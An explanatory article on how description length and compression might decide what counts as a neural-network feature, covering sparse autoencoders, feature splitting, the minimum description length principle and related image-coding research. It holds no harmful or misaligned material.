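# Description length and compression as criteria for what counts as a neural network feature

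## What is a network feature, and what is a description length?

A neural network is a program built from layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A language model turns a text into numbers, passes them through its layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. The list of numbers that a layer computes for an input is the layer's activation for that input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, try to break activations into features, which are parts that a person can name, such as "this text is in French" or "this line is computer code". How many features a network has, and how finely they divide what it represents, is an open question. One proposed answer, taken from data compression, is that the right features are those that allow the shortest description, in bits, of what goes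 on inside the network.

### Activations, dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

The single numbers in an activation, which are the outputs of individual neurons, are the obvious candidates for features, but many neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations. A direction is a fixed mixture of neurons, written as a vector of length one. The hypothesis is not established for large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out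 that neurons with mixed responses can arise without superposition.

If features are directions, an activation is approximately a weighted sum of them:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_D d_D

Here x is the activation, b is a constant offset, the d's are directions, and each f is the strength of one direction on this input. The set of directions is called a dictionary, and the number of directions, D, is its width. D usually exceeds the number of neurons, so many different sets of strengths would reproduce the same activation. Researchers narrow the choice by looking for a sparse solution, in which nearly all the strengths are zero.

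Suppose a layer has two neurons, so every activation is a pair of numbers, and four inputs produce the activations in the left column below. The first dictionary contains the directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1). The second contains both of these and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The offset b is zero.

| Activation | Weights on d₁, d₂ | Weights on d₁, d₂, d₃ |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| (0, 2) | 0, 2 | 0, 2, 0 |
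| (0, 4) | 0, 4 | 0, 4, 0 |
| (3, 4) | 3, 4 | 0, 0, 5 |
| Width D | 2 | 3 |
| Average nonzero weights (L0) | 1.25 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reproduce all four activations exactly. Adding the third direction lowers the average number of nonzero weights per input, written L0, from 1.25 to 1. A lower L0 means a sparser code, which here requires a wider dictionary. These results don't determine whether (0.6, 0.8) is a feature in its own right or only two features that happen to occur together.

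In practice nobody picks the directions by hand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns them from a large sample of another network's activations. Its first half, the encoder, multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias and replaces every negative result with zero. This yields D numbers, one for each unit of the SAE. Such a unit, together with its direction, is a latent, and a latent is a candidate for a feature. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each latent's value by its direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction x̂ of the original activation. Training adjusts both halves to make the following sum small, on average over the sample:

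‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |f_D|)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, whose weight λ the researcher sets. The penalty sums the latents' values as a workable substitute for counting the nonzero ones. As Barez and colleagues explain, a count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can't minimize it directly. In the toy case, the sum is 7 when (3, 4) is written with the first two directions and 5 when it is written with the third, so it also favours the wider dictionary. The directions must keep length one, because an SAE could otherwise lower its penalty by shrinking all its values and lengthening its directions, with no gain in sparsity. Some later designs drop the penalty. A top-k SAE, for example, keeps the k largest values for each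 input and sets the rest to zero.

### Width and feature splitting

The researcher chooses D before training starts, without a list of the network's true features to count. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a trained network's features are usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate them. The choice of D matters because SAEs of different widths trained on the same activations learn different latents.

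Feature splitting is when several narrower latents take the place of one broad latent as the dictionary grows. In the classic demonstration, from October 2023, Bricken and colleagues took a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations, at widths from 512 to 131,072. In one series they varied only the width and kept the weight of the sparsity penalty fixed. At width 512 they found one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. This latent appeared to be active throughout such strings. At width 4,096 they found three base64 latents. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to strings that decode to ordinary text. At width 16,384 they found many more.

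The three SAEs differ in granularity, meaning how finely their latents divide up base64 text, and none of them is wrong. The three latents at width 4,096 together covered roughly what the single latent at width 512 had covered, and the distinctions between them corresponded to patterns in the data. In the tokenised text, for instance, a single digit is never followed by another digit, so the digit latent carried information about what comes next. The number of base64 features found in the model is therefore one, three or many, depending on the width a person chose for the SAE.

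Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features, which an unlimited dictionary would recover and smaller dictionaries summarise. If so, choosing the correct dictionary width matters less than it seems to. They left open whether networks are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Later work gives reasons to question the conjecture. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares counting features to measuring a coastline, whose length grows as the ruler gets finer, potentially without bound. In its experiments on a toy task with a known limit on the number of meaningful features, the feature count levelled off as dictionaries grew when the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept rising at every width tested when the penalty was weak. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) traces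 feature splitting to the mathematics of optimal sparse dictionaries, which suggests that better training alone will not remove it.

A good reconstruction does not settle the matter either. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls it a fallacy to infer from a low loss that a method has recovered the true factors, since many decompositions can fit equally well and an unsupervised method needs further assumptions to single one out. Barez and colleagues report that even two SAEs of the same width often share fewer than half their latents when trained from different random seeds.

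Using sparsity to choose between dictionaries that reconstruct activations equally well tends to favor wider ones, because a wider dictionary can usually achieve a lower L0, as in the toy case. In the extreme, the dictionary has a separate entry for every activation in the sample, so L0 is 1 and the dictionary is merely a copy of the data. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) makes this objection and proposes using description length instead, which increases with the width of the dictionary as well as the number of active latents.

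### Bits, surprisal and entropy

A bit is one binary digit, a 0 or a 1. Sending one of four equally likely messages takes two bits, because two binary digits have four combinations. When some messages are more common than others, a sender can use fewer bits on average by giving the common ones shorter codewords. For example, three messages a, b and c with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 can have the codewords 0, 10 and 11. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can always tell where each one ends. The average length is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits, compared with 2 bits for codewords of equal length.

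In this example, each codeword's length equals −log₂ of the message's probability, so a message with probability 1/2 gets 1 bit and one with probability 1/4 gets 2 bits. Information theorists call this quantity the surprisal of the message. Every probability distribution has a code whose lengths equal the surprisals, up to rounding, and every code of this kind corresponds to a distribution. Grünwald calls this the most important observation in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. It lets us calculate description lengths from probabilities alone, without constructing the codewords.

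The average surprisal is the entropy of the distribution:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all possible messages. If the messages really do follow the distribution, no code has a shorter average length. Entropy is thus a floor on the cost of sending something, and it is highest when the outcome is hardest to predict.

Now take a latent that behaves like a heavily biased coin. It is active on 1 percent of inputs and silent on the other 99 percent, and for the moment only its being on or off matters. "Active" has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.64 bits. "Silent" has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.0145 bits. The average is

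0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits per input.

A sender can use less than one bit per input on average by encoding many inputs together, even though no single codeword is shorter than one bit. For example, a latent might be active on about ten of 1,000 inputs. Reporting its state input by input would take 1,000 bits. Listing the ten positions where it is active, with a ten-bit address for each, takes about 100 bits, and the best code averages about 81 bits, or 0.08 bits per input.

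A latent active on half of all inputs takes one bit per input to encode, the same as a fair coin toss. That is about twelve times as many bits as a latent active on 1 percent of inputs needs. How much a code saves on rare features depends on how accurate its probabilities are. A sender who built the code believing that the 1 percent latent was active 10 percent of the time would use about 0.18 bits per input, more than double the minimum. The length of a whole SAE code is the sum of these bits over all its latents, plus the bits needed to specify how strongly the active ones respond.

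### The two-part code and the MDL principle

So far the receiver has known the code in advance. In a fair accounting the sender must transmit that as well, or the sender could cheat by designing a code in which the single digit 1 stands for the entire data set. A two-part code closes the loophole. The sender first describes a hypothesis H about the data and then describes the data D with the help of that hypothesis. (D here stands for data, as is usual in this literature, and has nothing to do with the width of a dictionary.) The total length is

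L(H) + L(D | H)

Suppose exactly one digit in five is a 1 in a string of 10,000 binary digits, an example close to one that Grünwald uses. Sending the string as it stands takes 10,000 bits. A sender can instead state the number of 1s, which takes about 13 bits, and then encode the string with a code designed for that proportion, which uses about 0.72 bits per digit. The total is roughly 7,230 bits. The hypothesis "one digit in five is a 1" thus takes about 13 bits to state and shortens the rest of the message by about 2,780 bits. If the string came from a fair coin, stating the number of 1s would give almost no compression.

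A richer hypothesis usually lengthens the first part of the description and shortens the second. Grünwald illustrates this with curves fitted to points on a graph. A straight line takes few bits to state but may leave large errors to encode. A curve with enough coefficients to pass through every point leaves no errors, but the bits needed to state its coefficients cancel out that reduction, and such a curve tends to predict new points badly. The total is usually shortest for a curve of intermediate complexity.

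The minimum description length (MDL) principle turns this into a rule for choosing between hypotheses. Grünwald and Roos write in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) that the best explanation of a set of data "is provided by the shortest description of that data". The statistician Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle and its name in a 1978 paper that also analysed the two-part code. Grünwald's book *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (2007) covers the theory up to that date in detail.

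In Rissanen's philosophy, none of the competing hypotheses has to be true. A hypothesis is a language for stating regularities in the data, and a better language states them more briefly. This is part of the principle's appeal for research on features, since someone who doubts that a network contains a definite list of true features can still ask which dictionary gives the shortest account of its activations. Given a hypothesis, the data have a natural code, whose lengths are the surprisals under that hypothesis. The weak point is L(H), the length of the hypothesis itself, because no code for it is equally natural. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another.

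Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the scheme to SAEs. The decoder, which contains the dictionary, serves as the hypothesis, and the latents' values are the data encoded using it. The sender transmits the decoder once but sends new values for every input, so with enough inputs the values make up nearly all of the total description length.

The transfer is not exact, because MDL theory uses lossless codes, which let the receiver recover the original data exactly, while an SAE is lossy and its reconstruction is only close to the activation. Suppose the activation in the toy case is (3.1, 3.9). Setting the third latent to 5 gives (3, 4), with a squared error of 0.02. A lossless code would also send the leftover, (0.1, −0.1), while a lossy code accepts the error. A lossy description can always be shortened by allowing more error, so its length means little until one says how much error is acceptable.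 Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore fix a tolerance first and look for the shortest description among the SAEs that stay within it. They allow the error to be measured either by the distance between activation and reconstruction or by the harm to the network's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

### Activations and computation

So far, we have been describing a collection of activations, the numbers recorded at one layer. A short description of these numbers need not capture how the network produced them or what it did with them afterwards. Bricken and colleagues noted that because an SAE is trained only on activations, its latents could in theory reflect patterns in the text and have no bearing on how the network works. They therefore checked separately that switching latents off changed the model's predictions as expected.

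The alternative is to describe the computation, the steps by which the network gets from input to output. The network carries out those steps with its parameters, numbers that are fixed by training and stay the same for every input. Some of the methods that Shi and colleagues survey split the parameters into components instead of splitting the activations into directions. The same question about bits applies to these components, but the message to encode is now which components the network uses for a given input.

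## Why might units that are cheap to encode be the right ones?

The argument for choosing units by how few bits they take to encode predates sparse autoencoders and comes from research on perception. Sensory signals are redundant, meaning that some of them predict others. For example, neighbouring points in an image usually have similar brightness. Barlow (1989), in *Unsupervised Learning*, argued that this redundancy is the source of a brain's knowledge about its surroundings, and suggested "minimum entropy coding" as one possible way to acquire that knowledge.

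### Minimum-entropy codes and independence

A minimum-entropy code represents a signal without loss, using units whose individual entropies have the smallest possible sum. The physiologist Horace Barlow wanted such units because they would be independent or nearly independent. To learn, an animal has to judge how often events and combinations of events occur. Twenty on-off units have about a million joint states, far too many to count how often each one occurs. If the units are independent, the probability of any combination is the product of the units' own probabilities, so the animal needs only twenty numbers. In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) calls a code with independent units a factorial representation.

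An identity connects low cost with independence. The total correlation T of units a₁ to aₙ is the average, over inputs, of

log₂ [ p(a₁, …, aₙ) / (p(a₁) × … × p(aₙ)) ]

The logarithm of a fraction is a difference, so this average has two parts. The numerator contributes minus the joint entropy, and the denominator contributes the sum of the separate entropies. Rearranging gives

H(a₁) + … + H(aₙ) = H(a₁, …, aₙ) + T

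T is the number of extra bits per input that a sender uses by encoding each unit separately instead of jointly. It is zero when the units are independent and positive otherwise. A lossless recoding gives every input its own pattern of unit states, so the patterns have the same probabilities as the inputs. All lossless recodings therefore have the same joint entropy and can differ only in T, so the one that takes the fewest bits to encode separately is the one whose units are most independent.

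If two units are always in the same state, on for half of the inputs and off for the rest, coding them separately takes 2 bits per input, although their joint entropy is only 1 bit. Since the second unit adds no information, a sender can recode the pair as a single unit that uses 1 bit.

Less obvious cases need a search. Barlow et al. (1989), in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, started from a code that stores each keyboard character as seven binary digits. They showed how to find a minimum-entropy code when the probabilities of the possible inputs form a geometric progression, as those of characters in normal text nearly do. This case is easy because the digits can be made independent. For example, suppose four characters have probabilities 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, and are labeled 00, 01, 10 and 11 in that order. The first digit is 1 with probability 1/5 and the second with probability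 1/3, and the product is 1/15, the probability of the last character. The same holds for the other three characters, so the digits are independent, and their entropies add up to 1.64 bits. With the labels 00, 11, 10 and 01 instead, the digits' entropies add up to 1.89 bits.

Barlow et al. also proved that increasing the output's capacity, for instance by adding units, can lower the summed entropy. Suppose that nothing happens on 97 percent of inputs and that each of three rare events happens on 1 percent. Two on-off units can distinguish the four cases, but each unit has to be on for two of the events, and their summed entropy is 0.283 bits per input. Adding a third unit gives each event its own unit and lowers the sum to 0.242 bits, almost exactly the joint entropy.

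In a 2001 paper, Barlow conceded that the original hypothesis, which dates from the 1950s, overemphasised compression and economy in the number of neurons. Around two million nerve fibres run from the human eyes to the brain, yet the first visual area of the cortex alone has about a billion neurons. Tightly compressed codes also tend to keep many units active at once, which makes it hard to count how often any one event occurs. Barlow kept the goal of independence but favoured economy in the number of active neurons. Barlow added that the best code depends heavily on what the information is for, which weakens any claim that one code is right for every purpose.

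### Sparse coding of images

Olshausen and Field turned Barlow's goal into a working method in their 1996 paper *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. They cut photographs of natural scenes into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and wrote each patch as a weighted sum of 192 learned patterns. These patterns form a dictionary defined over pixels instead of neurons. They conjectured that any one image can be described by a few patterns from a large set, so they looked for a particular kind of low-entropy code, in which each weight is usually close to zero. Training minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the weights, as SAE training does.

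*Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) explains that a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and long tails has lower entropy than a Gaussian of the same variance. In its experiment on 16-by-16 image patches, training lowered the average entropy of a weight from 4.6 to 4.0 bits, with a reconstruction error of 10 percent of the image variance. The learned patterns were mostly short edges, each with its own position, orientation and scale. They closely resembled the patterns that simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to. Nothing in the training procedure referred to neurons, so this is some evidence that units with short encodings can be real ones.

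The penalty itself can be read as a number of bits. Suppose the sender's code assumes that the weights are independent and that the probability density of a weight a is proportional to e^(−θ|a|), where θ sets how quickly the density falls off. The surprisal of the weight is then a constant plus 1.44 θ|a| bits. Apart from the constant, the SAE penalty λ(|f₁| + … + |f_D|) is thus proportional to the number of bits needed to send the latents' values with this code. Leaving out the constant has no effect on training at a fixed width, but the code length includes it once for every latent, so it affects comparisons between dictionaries of different widths.

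Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, examined dictionaries with more patterns than the images have effective dimensions. The patterns in such a dictionary overlap, and the pressure towards sparsity selects only those needed to represent a given image.

### Autoencoders trained on description length

Two years before the first of these papers, Hinton and Zemel, in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*, derived a training objective for autoencoders from the MDL principle. The objective counts the bits needed to encode the hidden units' states and the reconstruction error. It leaves out the decoder, which the sender transmits only once.

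They also found that simply counting bits can overstate an input's description length. If two codes describe an input equally well, the sender can let one bit of an unrelated message decide between them. The receiver later works out what the two options were, sees which one the sender chose, and recovers that bit. Because the choice carries one bit of the other message, the input's effective description length is one bit shorter than the simple count. In general, the effective length is the average length over the codes in use minus the entropy of the choice among them.

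Hinton and Zemel's example used 200 small images of curves, each drawn through five points with random heights. An autoencoder with four groups of six units, which picks one unit per group for each image, needed about 7 bits for the code and 18 for the reconstruction error. A single group of 24 units needed 4 bits for the code and 36 for the error, so the divided code used 15 fewer bits per image. Each of the four groups came to represent the height of the curve segment between two neighbouring points. These are sensible parts, but they aren't the five heights that generated the images, and Hinton and Zemel set the number of groups themselves. Their objective also didn't count the bits needed to describe the decoder, so it didn't penalise a larger one.

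### Charging for the dictionary

Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, put the missing cost back and let the total choose the size of the dictionary. Their data were image patches, usually 8 by 8 pixels, and they called the patterns in the dictionary atoms. The total length is

L(residual | weights, dictionary) + L(weights | dictionary) + L(dictionary)

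The residual is the part of the image that the weighted sum of atoms does not explain. Ramírez and Sapiro sent it at the image's full precision of one grey level, so the receiver could recover every pixel exactly. They therefore did not have to choose a tolerance, as Ayonrinde and colleagues must for SAEs. To encode the residual, they modelled it as a mixture of random measurement noise and systematic model error.

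To send the weights for one patch, the sender states how many atoms are active, which ones they are, their signs and finally their sizes. With D atoms, of which k are active, the first two items cost

log₂ D + log₂ (number of ways to choose k atoms from D)

Identifying the active atoms this way takes about 41 bits when five of 250 atoms are active, and about 23 bits when five of 34 are. A larger dictionary therefore needs more bits to identify each active atom, and it shortens the total description only if it saves more than that through fewer active atoms or a smaller residual. In the example patch that Ramírez and Sapiro plot, identifying the active atoms took more bits than encoding their sizes. When they encoded many patches in sequence, they estimated how often each atom was active from the earlier patches, and used the surprisal under that estimate as the number of bits instead.

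Atoms learned from images look like pieces of images, and the code for the dictionary takes advantage of this. The sender predicts each pixel of an atom from its neighbours above and to the left and transmits only the prediction errors, so smooth atoms take fewer bits than jagged ones. Each pixel also needs ½ log₂ n bits for precision, where n is the number of training patches. For 64 pixels and 4,096 patches, that adds 384 bits per atom, and for four times as many patches it adds 448. The number of bits an atom saves grows much faster, roughly in proportion to the number of patches that use it. More data from the same source can therefore justify a larger dictionary, so the chosen size depends partly on how much data was sampled.

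Both sparsity and width are chosen to minimize the total description length. For each patch, the algorithm starts with no active atoms, adds whichever one shortens the description most, and stops when any further atom would lengthen it. Ramírez and Sapiro tried two ways of searching for the dictionary size. One starts with an empty dictionary and adds an atom at a time, retraining after each addition, until the total length stops falling. The other starts with a large dictionary and prunes the least used atoms until pruning no longer reduces the total.

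On a standard collection of photographs, the pruning search reduced 256 atoms to 250, and the resulting code needed 4.1 bits per pixel on test images, against 8 for the raw files. A comparison on a single photograph of boats bears more directly on granularity:

| Search | Atoms | Bits per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning a large dictionary | 170 | 5.13 |
| Adding atoms, full retraining | 34 | 5.19 |
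| Adding atoms, brief retraining | 20 | 5.22 |

The largest dictionary is more than eight times the size of the smallest, but the bit counts differ by less than 2 percent. Taken literally, the MDL principle favours the dictionary with 170 atoms. However, all three searches can get stuck in a local optimum, and their results depended on their starting points. The bit count therefore hardly constrains the number of atoms for this photograph.

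The code lengths were still useful for classifying textures. Ramírez and Sapiro learned one dictionary for each of several textures and assigned every point of a mosaic to the texture whose dictionary gave the shortest description of its surroundings. This labelled 77 percent of points correctly with single patches and 95.3 percent when they averaged over a neighbourhood. They call the method parameter-free, although they chose the patch width, the precision of the weights and the rule for predicting pixels by hand. They also treat probability models "only as a modeling tool" and do not claim that the atoms are the true parts of an image.

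### From cheap to real

Suppose the data come from independent causes, each either present or absent. Units that match the causes then have a total correlation of zero, so no lossless recoding can use fewer bits. But another recoding might use the same number. For example, if two causes a and b behave like fair coins, we can replace b with a unit that is on when exactly one of them is present. The new pair is also independent and takes 2 bits, so we can't identify the real causes by counting bits.

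The two pairs no longer tie when the causes are rare. If each cause is present on 10 percent of inputs, the real pair takes 0.94 bits to encode and the substitute pair takes 1.15. The middle column of the table shows this case, along with a third code that has separate units for "both", "only a" and "only b". In the right-hand column, each cause is still present on 10 percent of inputs, but the two occur together on 8 percent instead of 1 percent.

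| Units, coded separately | Bits, causes independent | Bits, causes correlated |
|---|---|---|
| a; b | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| a; exactly one of a and b | 1.15 | 0.71 |
| both; only a; only b | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Joint entropy (the minimum) | 0.94 | 0.68 |

When causes are correlated, the code that uses the real units becomes the longest of the three. The shortest has a unit for the combination, which a sparse dictionary can easily provide, as the direction (0.6, 0.8) did in the earlier toy case. We can therefore infer that the units with the shortest code are real only if the causes are both independent and sparse, and here they are not independent. The same problem arises for SAEs when a language model's features tend to occur together.

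Experiments with artificial data support the favourable case. When Olshausen and Field built images from independent, rarely active pixels, gratings or small striped patches, their algorithm recovered the components. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, generated images with independent pixels and compared how many bits ten dictionaries needed to encode them. The true dictionary, with one pattern per pixel, needed the fewest, at 4.89 bits per pixel. Several standard mathematical dictionaries needed 5.02 to 5.06, so the margin was small even under ideal conditions. A dictionary learned from natural photographs needed 7.45 bits per pixel for the same images.

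The results are harder to interpret for natural images, because nobody can list their true causes. Of the dictionaries tested on them, the learned one with 64 patterns needed the fewest bits, at 4.69 per pixel. Doubling it to 128 patterns raised this to 6.28, even though a larger dictionary can fit images more closely. Lewicki and Olshausen think this is probably because their code assumes independent weights, which becomes less accurate as more patterns are added and overlap. Adding units can shorten the code, as Barlow et al. proved, but only if the units stay close to independent.

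Lewicki and Olshausen also measured JPEG, the common image format. JPEG builds images from mathematically convenient waves, whose weights take 5.48 bits per pixel when coded independently. JPEG itself needed only about 4.36 bits at the same precision, because it reduces the redundancy among the weights. Patterns that take many bits to encode separately can therefore take fewer under a code that exploits the dependence between them.

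## Can counting bits reveal how many features there are?

Researchers have to choose an SAE's width without knowing how many features the network has. In 2023 a team at Anthropic suggested that the correct width might be the one that gives the shortest description of the activations, measured in bits. The idea worked on artificial data, but nobody appears to have made it work on a language model.

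They wanted something better than the rules of thumb in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which the AI safety company released in December 2022. Conjecture built artificial activations from known random directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and checked whether an SAE would find them. The SAE found nearly all of them when its dictionary was one to eight times the true number of directions, although larger dictionaries needed a stronger sparsity penalty.

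Conjecture then looked for signs of the right width that do not require knowing the list of true features. One sign was latents that never activate, since on the artificial data they appeared only when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. Another was a range of penalties over which the losses hardly changed. Conjecture also compared dictionaries of different widths, reasoning that two dictionaries that agree are probably both right because there are many possible wrong dictionaries and only one right one.

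### Features as the simplest factorization

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a collection of informal research notes, proposed to define features as "the simplest factorization of the activations". If this definition works, it answers two questions at once: what a feature is, and how many of them there are. The factorization is

A = SD

Each row of A is the activation for one input. The matching row of S holds the weights for that input, most of them zero, and each row of D is one direction in the dictionary. In this formula D is a matrix, and its number of rows is the dictionary's width. The simplest factorization is the one with the least "total information", meaning the number of bits needed to write down both S and D.

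Anthropic estimated the total information in the two matrices by sorting the entries of each into a histogram with 100 bins, treating the share of entries in each bin as its probability, and summing the surprisals of all the entries. A wider dictionary has more entries and usually takes more bits, while a sparser S usually takes fewer.

This crude code uses one histogram for all of S, so it cannot save bits by giving common and rare latents different probabilities, as a separate code for each latent would. The largest entry in any of the experiments sets the range of the bins, so the precision of the weights also depends on which experiments are run. Anthropic expected to change the formula as the work went on.

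### The bounce in artificial data

Anthropic tested the measure on data with a known number of features. The researchers generated sparse vectors, choosing how many entries each had and how many were nonzero, and randomly projected them into 32 dimensions. They used the projected vectors as activations, and the true number of features was the number of entries in each original vector.

They then tried to recover the sparse vectors with a classical dictionary-learning algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The first step holds the dictionary fixed and finds the weights for each input that minimise the same kind of sum as in SAE training, a problem known as the LASSO. The second step holds the weights fixed and computes the dictionary that minimises the squared error. They repeated the procedure for different dictionary sizes and penalty strengths, and plotted each solution's error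 against its total information.

A good solution on this plot has a low error and a low bit count. The frontier consists of the solutions that no other solution beats on both. As the dictionary grew, the solutions "bounced" at the true number of features. Solutions of that size occupied the frontier and also came closest to the true directions on a score that Conjecture had introduced. The score averages the cosine of the angle between each true direction and the learned direction closest to it.

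A calculation with made-up numbers shows how a bounce can arise. Suppose there are 64 features in 32 dimensions, four features are active on each input, and their strengths vary independently. One bin of the histogram contains only zeros, and the nonzero strengths are spread evenly over the other 99. The table compares three dictionaries that reproduce the activations with about the same precision on a sample of 10,000 inputs.

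| Dictionary | Nonzero weights per input | Bits per input for S | Bits per input for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 directions, one per dimension | 32 | about 200 | 0.7 |
| The 64 true directions | 4 | 48 | 1.4 |
| 128 directions, each true one twice | 4 | 52 | 2.7 |

The narrowest dictionary cannot use a sparse code without large errors, so it needs many bits for the weights. The widest dictionary has two copies of each direction, and each copy handles half of the inputs on which the feature is active. The sender has to specify which copy is used, which takes one extra bit for each active feature without reducing the error. A direction for a pair of features would not help much either, because one weight cannot convey two strengths that vary independently.

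Anthropic wrote that bounces in real data "would seem like significant evidence" that there are real features to find. That inference assumes that data without a definite number of features would not bounce. The experiment could not test this assumption because every artificial data set was built with a definite number of features. Earlier work on images also gives reason for caution. Lewicki and Olshausen needed fewer bits with 64 patterns than with 128, but that does not mean that photographs have 64 features.

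Even a genuine bounce might reflect the text more than the network. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their language model, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the scrambled model's activations. Many of the SAE's latents still responded to a single piece of text, such as "file" or "nature". Such regularities in the text shorten a code for the activations whether or not the network uses them.

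### Features that occur together

In Anthropic's experiment, the dictionaries on the frontier were also the closest to the true features. When features tend to occur together, a dictionary can have one of these properties without the other. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports experiments on artificial data with correlated features, in which an SAE with too low an L0 mixed those features in its latents. It reconstructed the data better than an SAE with the correct features.

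Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, work out when mixing helps. In their model, each concept is present or absent, and the concepts' directions are at right angles. Each concept that the reconstruction omits or wrongly includes adds 1 to the squared error. Suppose there are three concepts a, b and c, each present on 10 percent of inputs, and an SAE with only two latents. If each latent represents a single concept, the SAE must leave out one concept, and its average squared error is 0.10.

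Suppose a and b occur together on 8 percent of inputs, as in the correlated case of the previous section. The SAE can use one latent for a and b together and the other for c. It then makes an error only when exactly one of a and b is present. This happens on 4 percent of inputs, so the average error falls to 0.04. If a and b were independent, the same dictionary would have an error of 0.18. In general, replacing the latent for b with a mixed one lowers the error whenever b occurs with a more often than without it.

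Mencattini and colleagues also trained SAEs on 20 artificial concepts in six dimensions, with a penalty on latents that mix concepts. As the latents became purer, either more of them were active or the error grew. Their theory measures description length by L0 and leaves out the bits for the dictionary, so it is not a direct test of total information. The worked example also concerns SAEs with fewer latents than concepts, whereas the bounce occurs when the two numbers are equal. SAEs can recover correlated features, as Conjecture's did with its artificial ones when the penalty was right. But nobody knows whether an SAE for a language model is wide enough, and if it isn't, the solutions on the frontier may be mixtures.

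### The search in language models

Conjecture had already found that signs of the right dictionary size can fail outside artificial data. It trained SAEs on a small six-layer language model and saw no permanently silent latents, even in the largest dictionaries. The losses had no clear peak to mark the best settings, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different features. Conjecture took this as very weak evidence that the model, whose activations had 256 dimensions, represented more than 100,000 features. One of the researchers later regretted publishing that number because many readers had made too much of it. The same researcher strongly suspected that the training had been too short.

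Anthropic followed up in October 2023 with *Towards Monosemanticity*. Bricken and colleagues first looked for the SAE that minimised "the total information of the autoencoder and the data". On their one-layer language model, this total did not generally correlate with sparsity or with how interpretable the latents seemed. An SAE with hundreds of active latents per input and a low error could have less total information than a sparser one with a higher error. One plausible reason is that the data's share of the total includes the bits needed to correct the reconstruction, which favours an accurate code even if it is dense.

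This shows that total information fails as a general score for SAEs, but it tests the bounce less decisively, because the SAEs in that comparison had different errors and the bounce concerns which width needs the fewest bits at a given error. Still, Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had "not yet seen compelling signs of life" for the information-based definition on real data. They chose their SAEs by other means, including reading examples that activated the latents and checking how often each latent was active.

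One possible explanation is that the dictionaries were still too small. Wider dictionaries kept producing more latents, including rarer ones, and Bricken and colleagues took this to mean that they had not found all of the model's features. If a true number exists, it could be beyond the range they searched.

The training method can also hide a bounce. When Bricken and colleagues added a constant offset to their artificial data, no bounce appeared until they gave the SAEs a matching offset to learn, even though the number of true features stayed the same. A missing bounce in a language model could therefore reflect an unidentified mismatch between the SAE and the activations.

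The remaining possibility is that no correct number exists. A vision network, for example, may represent the orientation of a curve, which can take any value around a circle. Anthropic's May 2023 notes mention a network that covers this circle with about ten neurons, each for a different range of orientations. A dictionary could use ten directions or a hundred, and the data would give no reason to prefer either number. Bricken and colleagues suggested that such continuous families might explain why features keep splitting, and acknowledged that the question of the correct number "may not be well-posed".

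As of late 2026, there appears to be no published report of a bounce in a language model, although such results often appear in informal notes and are easy to miss. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite the 2023 experiment and report a similar minimum for SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. For the language model GPT-2, they compare one existing SAE with two extreme codes, which is not enough to locate a minimum.

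*Superposition as Lossy Compression* uses entropy in another way, to count "effective features". It adds up each latent's values over a sample and divides by the sum for all latents to get that latent's share of the total activity. The effective number of features is 2 raised to the entropy of these shares in bits. Four latents with equal shares count as four features. Three latents with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 have an entropy of 1.5 bits, so they count as about 2.8.

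The count has been plausible for small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on tasks with a known structure. It was 12 for networks that reverse a sequence and 10 for networks that sort one, whether the researchers compiled the network from a program or trained it from scratch. When they compressed the networks into fewer dimensions than the count, performance deteriorated and eventually collapsed, so the counts seem to correspond to something the networks need.

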